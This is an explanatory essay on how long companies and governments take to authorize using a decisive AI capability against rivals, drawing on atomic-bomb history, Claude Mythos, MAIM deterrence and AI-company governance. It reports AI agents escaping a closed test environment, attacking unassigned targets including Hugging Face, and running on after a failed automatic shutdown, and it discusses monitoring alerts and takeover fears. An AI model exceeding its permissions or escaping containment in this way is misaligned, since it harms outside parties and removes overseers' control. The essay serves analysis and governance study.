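# Decision latency in companies and governments before using a decisive AI capability

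## What decision latency is and why an AI lead makes it matter

Decision latency is the time between having a working capability and issuing an authorized order to use it. Every organization whose members must agree before it acts has some decision latency. It matters for AI because a company or government may one day briefly have a system that no rival can match.

Suppose an AI laboratory finds in early March that its new model could break into the computer systems of every competing project and disable them. The nearest rival is about four months behind and will probably have a similar model in July. Before the engineers who ran the test can go ahead, their managers have to believe the result, someone has to write down exactly what the model would do and to whom, and executives, lawyers and directors have to agree. They may well conclude that an attack on other firms' property is a matter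 for the government, which has its own committees, lawyers and allies to consult. If all this lasts until August, the rival will probably have caught up before the laboratory can use its advantage.

The case is invented, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, has described capabilities of roughly this size. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He pointed to an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei was warning about AI outside its developers' control, but a company able to do something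 similar on purpose would face the decision in the example.

### The terms

A *decisive AI capability* is an AI system whose use could stop rival AI development or settle a strategic contest. This is narrower than *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A model that could keep every competitor from finishing a training run would be a decisive AI capability, even if its owner were far from dominating the world.

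Bostrom treated having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it as separate questions, and gave reasons why a human group might hesitate where an AI would not. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability to halt everyone else's progress and the "plausible political will" to do so. By this definition, a weapon that kills nearly everyone might suit a terrorist group but gives no advantage to a democracy, which would never use it. Bostrom's separation is more convenient for studying delay, since decision latency is the time between having the ability and agreeing to use it. But Pimpale has a point, because a government that needs two years to agree has no practical option to act if a rival is one year behind.

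The term *pivotal act* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. An entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines it broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Such an act need not be directed against a rival. In one of the entry's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe. The narrower sense, which raises the problem of delay, is a single act, usually imagined as done with AI, that ends the period in which some project could build catastrophic AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning for such acts, listed the forms they might take in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022): hacking competitors and destroying their data, physically destroying AI hardware, running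 mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means, or making threats.

A *pivotal process* reaches the same end through many steps taken by many people and institutions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) illustrates the difference with an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. The process requires many more decisions, and one reader who replied to Critch feared that every unnecessary step would slow the most careful project until it acted too late.

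Amodei's September plan resembles a pivotal process, though it aims to slow AI development rather than end the danger for good. Its three steps are to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate among companies in democracies, and coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take the first step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work by November. For the second step, he had an early outline of possible legislation.

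A *lead* is the time, in calendar months, until the nearest rival reaches the same capability. It is easy to confuse with a gap in test scores or in power.

### The stages and their clocks

Between the capability and the order lie up to seven stages. Each has its own clock.

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | the working capability exists | people with authority believe in it enough to act |
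| Proposal | those people ask what they could do with it | a specific act, with a target and a method, reaches someone who can approve it |
| Company approval | the proposal reaches the company's leadership | the last person or body in the company able to refuse has agreed |
| Government deliberation | officials receive the proposal | the head of government has a recommendation and chooses |
| Legal authorization | lawyers receive a specific act to review | the person entitled to approve it signs the necessary document |
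| Allied consultation | the first ally hears of the plan | the allies have answered, or the government decides to go on without them |
| Order | the last approval is in place | the order reaches the people who will carry it out |

In real decisions, these stages can overlap or repeat. Lawyers may begin work while officials are still arguing, and a doubtful ally can send everyone back to the proposal. Recognition can also happen more than once. A chief executive who has watched the model work for three weeks may be fully convinced but still have to persuade a minister who first heard of it that morning. A single *veto point*, a person or body whose refusal stops the act, can end the sequence at almost any stage.

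Decision latency starts after engineers have aligned the system, meaning made it pursue the aims they intend, and tested whether it works. It ends when people begin to carry out the act. The start can be hard to identify because engineers run tests for different reasons. Testing to find out whether the model can do the job is still part of building the capability, but repeating a successful test because a director does not believe the first result counts as recognition time, which is part of decision latency.

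### Who decides

The number of stages depends on who holds the system. A company acting alone needs only recognition, a proposal, its own approval and an order, so it could be quick. It would also have to break the law in most of the ways that Critch lists, and it would need secrecy. Pimpale's example is an AI laboratory's drone swarm, which is useful only while the state does not know about it. Secrecy leaves fewer people who can object or who might spot a mistake.

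The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a leading company could gain this kind of power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) writes that it might keep its best AI for internal use and rapidly develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Or it might sell its AI to the police and the armed forces until they relied on it entirely. If the AI were really loyal to the chief executive, the company would then control the decision even where the state appeared to.

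A company that brings in its government must go through every stage in the table, which is the longest route. Critch favors something close to this. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has a decisive one, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. The timing of such a demonstration matters a good deal for decision latency, because officials who have seen an earlier model at work have already done part of the recognition stage before the latency period begins.

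A government that already controls the system doesn't need a company to approve its use or hand it over. Bostrom expected that large powers might monitor AI projects or take control of them if they saw explosive growth in AI capability coming. Grace notes that he distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it. A laboratory could therefore keep all its engineers and its building but lose the authority to decide whether to use the system.

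As of late 2026, American companies still hold the AI systems. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A decision today would therefore begin inside a company, which would choose when to contact the federal government. That could change quickly if officials came to see a model as a weapon.

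Pimpale also asks whether a rogue employee with a few hours' control of a superintelligent system, or coup leaders with a few days' control, could seize a decisive advantage. Such people would have almost no decision latency because they wouldn't ask anyone for authorization. A safeguard that requires more signatures slows legitimate decision-makers but not these people, unless the system cannot run without the signatures.

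### How much lead is enough

A lead is useful only if it exceeds the total of all the delays. Write L for the lead, A for the time spent on aligning and testing, D for decision latency and E for the time needed to carry out the act. The condition is then

L > A + D + E.

In the invented case, L is about 120 days. If the laboratory spends 60 days making the model safe to use and the operation needs 20, that leaves 40 days in total for everyone in the table to decide. Yudkowsky's argument for forceful action involves a similar time limit. In a passage that Critch quotes, he writes of stopping one rival laboratory from destroying the world "six months later", and perhaps an open-source group a year later.

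Actual leads are short. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. On November 26, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, and called them "neck and neck". On December 1, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making AI risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

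The decision-makers also would not know precisely how large their lead is. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models, so a company can learn little from published scores about what a rival is running internally, and it may believe it has a four-month lead when it has only one month.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters think even so short a lead could be decisive. They expect progress to compound once AI systems do most AI research, so the gap between first and second keeps growing. The leader can then use its better AI to build better weapons and stop all other AI programs, by threat or by attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from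 substantially superhuman ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this in a guest note to Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Pimpale adds that today's AI, built on large language models, would probably take months to years to go from human level to strongly superhuman. Several projects might advance together, with none far ahead.

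Much of this disagreement depends on how fast AI can improve itself, and the evidence has shifted toward the faster view in 2026. Faster progress can make a small lead decisive without giving people more time to decide how to use it. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a company three months ahead may have a much larger lead in capability, but its directors still have only three months in which to meet.

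The condition above assumes that the option disappears when the rival catches up to the March model, but the window stays open if by July the leader has something much better that can block whatever the rival can now do. Bostrom allowed for this, writing that a project that starts its rapid growth just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. A decision-maker who counts on this is betting that the gap will keep widening and that nobody will steal the model in the meantime. Pimpale expects the opposite temptation, to take the first workable opportunity because waiting lets competitors catch up.

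### The evidence on delay

No one has yet used a decisive AI capability, so every estimate of how long each stage of the decision would take comes from historical analogy, exercises or smaller decisions about AI. Relying on such indirect evidence is the main weakness of any estimate.

The nearest historical parallel is probably the American lead in atomic weapons. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, in Pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that the window was short. Several senior military figures wanted a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead. The window closed without an order to attack, and we cannot tell from the dates alone whether Washington was slow or had decided against it. Decision latency can be measured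 cleanly only in cases that end in an order, and those may well be the cases in which people agreed unusually fast.

Exercises have the reverse problem. The participants know that nobody will die, and the organizers need to finish by the end of the day.

Decisions inside AI companies are closer to the subject but much less consequential. A company that delays a training run breaks no law and can change its mind the following week. Knowing the length of a delay also isn't enough to know how much lead was lost. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's recent decision to delay a training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. They estimated that this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think that estimate is slightly too low.

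It is hard to say whether the smaller decisions overstate or understate decision latency. A proposal to disable other companies' computers should face more legal review and more objections than a proposal to postpone a training run. But Critch predicted that a team that had built such a weapon would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

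## How long governments take to believe in a new technology

In the recognition stage, a technical result has to reach an official, who must believe it, judge it urgent and assign someone to deal with it. The recognition lag is the time this takes.

Any of these steps can fail. The people who understand the result may know no one in government, or may keep quiet until they have run a better test. An official who hears of the result usually cannot check it, and has to decide whether to trust a messenger who may want a grant or have a product to sell. Even an official who believes it may put it aside because a war has just broken out, or the job may go to a committee that has no money and can only write reports. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case nothing happens.

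There are good historical dates for this stage, but they do not all measure the same thing. In 1939 nobody could build an atomic bomb, so American officials had to decide whether to believe a prediction. The Soviet bomb of 1949 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 already worked, and governments ought to believe in a technology sooner when there is something to test.

### The American uranium program

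In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, warning that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that the German government was probably supporting the research. The letter took more than two months to reach the president. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe, while the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* attributes it to the outbreak of war on September 1.

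Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, finally presented the letter on October 11, 1939. The president was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but over breakfast the next morning he became convinced that atomic energy was worth exploring. A new Uranium Committee took charge of the problem and held its first meeting ten days after Sachs's first visit.

Lyman Briggs, who directed the government's standards bureau, was in charge. His committee reported on November 1 and asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first government money, $6,000, arrived in February 1940. University laboratories did most of the work over the next year, largely with funds from private foundations.

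Physicists had not yet given Briggs much to act on. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. A bomb would need a reaction driven by fast neutrons, and nobody had enough enriched uranium to test whether one was possible. Some of the apparent disbelief in 1940 was therefore a reasonable wait for evidence.

By early 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence was pressing for faster work. A colleague passed his case on to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's new defense research committee, and warned him that Briggs was too slow and the British were ahead. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The reviewers reported in May that a bomb was possible, but not before 1945. A second panel reported on July 11 that it could not promise immediate applications either.

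Several days later, Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study an atomic weapon. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rarer and more easily split form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion. Existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which might be ready in about two years. Gosling treats this report as the turning point because it contained specific plans from scientists whom both Bush and Roosevelt trusted. The report had errors, including its dismissal of plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. But it gave officials a weight, a method and a date, which are much easier to act on than a general statement that bombs are conceivable.

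Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development but not to go on to production without another presidential decision. A third academy review, which confirmed the main British conclusions, went to the White House on November 27, and Roosevelt returned it on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten "OK". The Department of Energy describes this as tentative approval to build a bomb. When Bush reported in March that a bomb might be possible in 1944, Roosevelt replied within two days that time was "very much of the essence".

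Nearly two and a half years passed between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's handwritten OK. Waiting for Roosevelt took up only about four months of that, and the last part of the wait probably delayed the program little, because Bush had already appointed its scientific leaders. Most of the time passed between Roosevelt's first expression of interest and the arrival of a report good enough to justify a large program.

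### The Soviet program

Soviet intelligence learned of the British work only a couple of months after Bush did. On September 25, 1941, its London station reported to Moscow on the plans for a uranium bomb. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that such reports might be disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. In the spring of 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin with independent evidence. He had noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their work had become secret.

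On September 28, 1942, a year after the first report from London, Stalin's wartime cabinet ordered uranium research to resume. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory the following March. He read the stolen documents and thought them invaluable, but his laboratory stayed small. The crash program began only on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin created a special committee under Beria that could draw resources from the whole economy.

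Moscow took almost four years to get from the first good intelligence to full commitment. Disbelief explains only part of the delay. For much of the period the German army was deep inside the country, and the Soviet Union had little uranium. But resources were still scarce and the country was exhausted in August 1945, when Moscow committed fully after Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked and that the United States would use it. Kurchatov had believed in the bomb for two years by then but had not been able to make Stalin treat it as urgent.

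### Detecting the Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, without announcing it. On September 3, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. More flights followed, and laboratories analyzed the samples to identify and date the explosion. On September 19, a panel of experts led by Vannevar Bush and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer reviewed the results and agreed that they were consistent with an atomic explosion. President Truman told the public on September 23, 25 days after the test and 20 days after the plane collected the first radioactive sample.

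Much of the speed came from preparation. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had given the air force responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, so by 1949 aircraft were already flying detection routes and specialists knew what to look for. Fallout was also physical evidence that several laboratories could examine separately, so nobody had to rely on an informant.

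Even so, recognition was uneven across the government. On September 20, a day after the panel met, the CIA issued an estimate that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably get one in mid-1953. Truman, too, told a reporter in January 1953, just after leaving office, that he was not convinced the Russians had a working bomb. He could announce the finding without being sure of it because the announcement committed him to very little. After the announcement, he took another four months to decide on a response, the hydrogen bomb.

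### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and limited access to selected organizations that would use it for defense. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks the same day to warn them about it, so the government had no recognition lag when measured from the announcement.

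February 24 is a much better starting point than the announcement on April 7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, records that staff began using an early version that day, after a 24-hour safety review. Signs of unusual ability had already appeared during training, on dates that the company does not give. February 24 is only an approximate start because the early version may have been weaker than the finished model.

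| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since February 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | February 24 | 0 |
| Vice President Vance and Bessent question AI company heads about security | about March 31 | about 35 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos; Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | April 7 | 42 |
| White House chief of staff and Bessent meet Amodei | April 17 | 52 |
| White House releases an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | June 2 | 98 |
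| Administration orders Anthropic to limit Mythos to US citizens | June 12 | 108 |

Officials learned about the model easily because the company told them. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* cites a source saying that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. Some technical staff may have known even earlier, since government organizations were among the model's outside testers. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vance and Bessent held a call with Amodei and the heads of other technology companies a week before the announcement. Reaching the banks was easier because many of their chief executives happened to be in Washington already for an industry meeting, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) noted.

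Many officials found the warnings hard to believe because they distrusted Anthropic, which the Pentagon was fighting in court at the time. A Trump adviser told Axios that the April 17 meeting was partly meant to "determine what is bullsh-t" (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, an influential White House adviser on AI and a frequent critic of the company, asked on a podcast whether the warnings were a tactic, but decided that they were "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model by then and called it a "step up". Claims about software flaws are relatively easy to check, since another expert can try the attack. It would be much harder to test in a few days whether a model would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

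One senior official called the model's appearance a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

Progress then slowed. The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge, but other officials wanted more say and resented his control over access, according to Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. When agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, it said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency, but Axios' *Scoop*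 (2026) reported that the agency still had no access on April 21. CISA got full access about three months or more after Anthropic's own staff did. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) added that Cairncross's office had still set no clear rules for using Mythos. Other agencies also complained in June about the lack of clear rules, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.

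The executive order was meant to set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that President Trump was due to sign it on May 21, with company leaders invited, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Raw Story reports that Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order, which angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who later got him to sign a reduced version. By then senior officials had known about Mythos for at least two months but still disagreed about how much it should change policy.

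### Alarm and readiness to act

These steps fall short of readiness to use Mythos against a rival. The officials who met in April mostly asked how to protect banks and which organizations should have the model. A White House official told Boak and O'Brien that new technology would need a period of technical evaluation even for ordinary government work. The White House called the April 17 meeting "introductory". When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

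The June 12 restriction was forceful but defensive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the administration imposed it partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. The government may also have secret plans for offensive use. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos by April, but outsiders can't tell what for.

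How long recognition took therefore depends on which action is used to measure it. Officials believed in Mythos enough to call a meeting within 42 days and to issue a mild executive order within 98. Roosevelt's government believed in uranium enough to spend $6,000 long before it would spend millions. Attacking a rival's AI projects would require much more confidence than these steps, because a mistake could start a war. The 42 days are therefore best read as a minimum for an attack, and they come from a case where the developer volunteered the information and others could check it.

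Meanwhile, other companies were catching up. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said in April that they would have similar systems "in a few months". Ramkumar and colleagues reported that by early May OpenAI had previewed a model with comparable hacking abilities. CISA therefore got full access to Mythos only after a second company had a similar model.

### Deterrence that depends on recognition

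A government also has to recognize what its rivals are building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that depends on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the rest through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

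The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but the timing is different. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until the bombs have fallen, which nobody will fail to notice. A state that threatens sabotage has to move before its rival finishes. Write W for the time from the first sign that the saboteur could detect to the moment the rival has a decisive AI capability, R for recognition, P for the rest of the decision and S for the sabotage itself. The threat works only if

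R + P + S < W.

Suppose W is 120 days and the sabotage takes 20. If recognition takes 25 days, as it did in 1949, the government has 75 days left to propose, review and approve an attack on a major power. If recognition takes a year, as it took Moscow to get from the first London report to a modest research order, the government cannot carry out its threat in time.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to expect problems with R and W. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but progress may come from a better algorithm, which is much harder to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American companies spent on comparable ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 surprised them. A sudden breakthrough would shorten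 W, perhaps to days. The United States and China also each have many laboratories for the other to watch, any of which might put out false information.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected some of these difficulties and proposed to rely on espionage, with AI-assisted verification later on. The AI Frontiers commentary describes security at American laboratories as lax, while Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, so espionage may work better for China than for the United States. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That seems plausible if the government understands what is happening, but good espionage does not guarantee understanding. Moscow had excellent sources on the Anglo-American bomb but gave its own program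 full priority only after Hiroshima, though the reports may have seemed less alarming because Britain and the United States were its allies at the time.

States would also have to agree on what they were looking for. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. In 1949 the line was an atomic explosion, and the fallout left little doubt that one had occurred. A training run for a dangerous model looks much like a training run for a better chatbot. In late February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, a foreign observer would have seen the company training its next product.

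This kind of uncertainty can lead to attacks as well as missed chances to attack. A government that knows it tends to recognize things late has a reason to act on weaker evidence. It might then mistakenly bomb a data center that was running a shopping service, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike first.

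## Who must approve inside an AI company

Once people in a company believe its model could stop rival projects, someone has to propose using it that way and others have to agree. The leading AI companies have published rules for deciding whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. Using a model against a competitor is a different kind of decision, so staff would first have to work out who had the authority to make it.

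### The route of a proposal

In the invented case, the engineers who ran the test in March would probably take their idea to the head of research, who would ask the company's safety reviewers for an opinion. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities, this group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The reviewers can therefore advise against a plan but cannot veto it.

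These procedures might not cover a deliberate attack at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. A model that attacks a rival on the orders of the company's managers is not getting around human oversight.

The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, would probably cause the first long delay. Breaking into another company's computers is a federal crime in the United States. Delaware corporate law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, allows them to pursue only lawful business. A director who knowingly approves a crime breaches a duty to the company, even if the crime would benefit it. The general counsel usually has no formal veto, but few executives would go ahead after a written warning that they might go to prison. The counsel would probably advise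 them to take the matter to the government.

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five members with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November, which lets them choose the other three. If all seven directors voted, a founder who wanted the attack would need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust. The trustees have no vote on the attack, and they could replace directors who supported it only if they learned of the plan in time.

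The proposal might never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Boards generally leave everyday business to executives and keep unusual matters for themselves. A careful lawyer would insist on a board vote before an attack on other companies, but a chief executive in a hurry might not seek that advice.

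At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This veto may not cover a model that OpenAI uses secretly and never releases. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they might be reluctant to overturn a decision they had helped to make. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the researcher who doubted that a small lead would be decisive, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

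Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no independent board of this kind. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Alphabet's chief executive and board rank above these councils, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about half the shareholder votes. A proposal to use a decisive capability would probably have to pass through more layers of management than at Anthropic, and reach people who also have search and advertising businesses to protect.

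Outside investors have little formal say at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can exert pressure, as they did in 2023 after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned four days later. Some investors, including Amazon and Google at Anthropic and Microsoft at OpenAI, also supply the computers that run the models. A supplier that learned of a planned attack could refuse to host it. Google's own AI laboratory would be one of the likely targets.

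### How fast a board can legally act

The law would not delay a willing board much. Delaware's corporate statute sets no minimum notice for a special board meeting. Company bylaws usually do, often a day or two, but directors can waive the notice and attend by telephone. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of directors can hold a valid meeting, and a majority of those present can approve an act. Under these default rules, four directors on a board of seven could meet and three of them could approve the attack. The three directors chosen by Anthropic's founders could therefore win a vote if only one of the trust's directors attended.

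Directors can also act without meeting if they all consent in writing, which can be done by email and might take an hour. One director can block this by refusing, but the others can then call a meeting and outvote that director. Delaware law also lets a director sign a consent in advance, to take effect up to 60 days later when a stated event occurs.

A public listing adds disclosure duties for Anthropic but gives its shareholders no vote on such an act. American public companies must report certain events within four business days, including the departure of a director or chief executive, so a boardroom fight that ended in a dismissal would soon become public. No rule specifically requires a company to announce a planned attack, but its lawyers would have to check whether silence made earlier statements to investors misleading. Everyone who knew of the plan would have inside information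 and could not legally trade the shares. Shareholders might also sue afterwards. The extra legal review and the added risks for directors would probably add days to the decision.

So a board whose members already agreed could approve an attack within hours. Reaching agreement would probably take much longer. The companies' decisions to pause their own work in 2026 give some evidence of how long.

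### The pauses of 2026

| Decision | First sign of trouble | Decision to stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tests, then pauses some training | late May | July 19 for the tests, late July for the training | after two weeks for the training, though the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI restricts work on its Astra model | early August | August 6–7 | piece by piece, with much of the work still paused on August 18 |
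| OpenAI stops its most capable models | September 20 | September 20 | October 1 |
| Anthropic pauses some training | late July | late July or August | after several weeks |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | none | announced November 30 | planned for January |

The first pause followed the summer incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked other companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorized internet access to May 26. An internal team noticed such behavior within days. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, security staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. The leaders of the outage response did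 not know how significant the internal team's earlier observations were.

Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin halting the tests that day. On July 20 it connected the activity to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it disclosed its involvement the next day. OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognize the problem and less than a day to begin halting the tests. For most of those eight weeks, some employees had important evidence that the people running the response lacked.

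The pause in training came slightly later, in late July, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models meant for release. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI did not announce the two-week pause until August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety.

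OpenAI decided faster about Astra, an unreleased model. Its staff tested the model for a few days and concluded on the night of August 6 that they could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether Astra might have reached it but did not need to invent a response.

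On September 20 another OpenAI model under training reached the internet without permission. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By that standard the run went on for about two hours too long. The staff may have been arguing about what to do, or may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked.

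OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models the same day and resumed on October 1, as it later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It told the public about the pause on September 25. Kahn reported that before resuming, OpenAI intended to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system again to look for others. Most of the eleven days probably went into this work rather than debate.

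The company also moved toward a more formal approval process. On September 28, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Writing and reading these documents will probably make future restarts slower.

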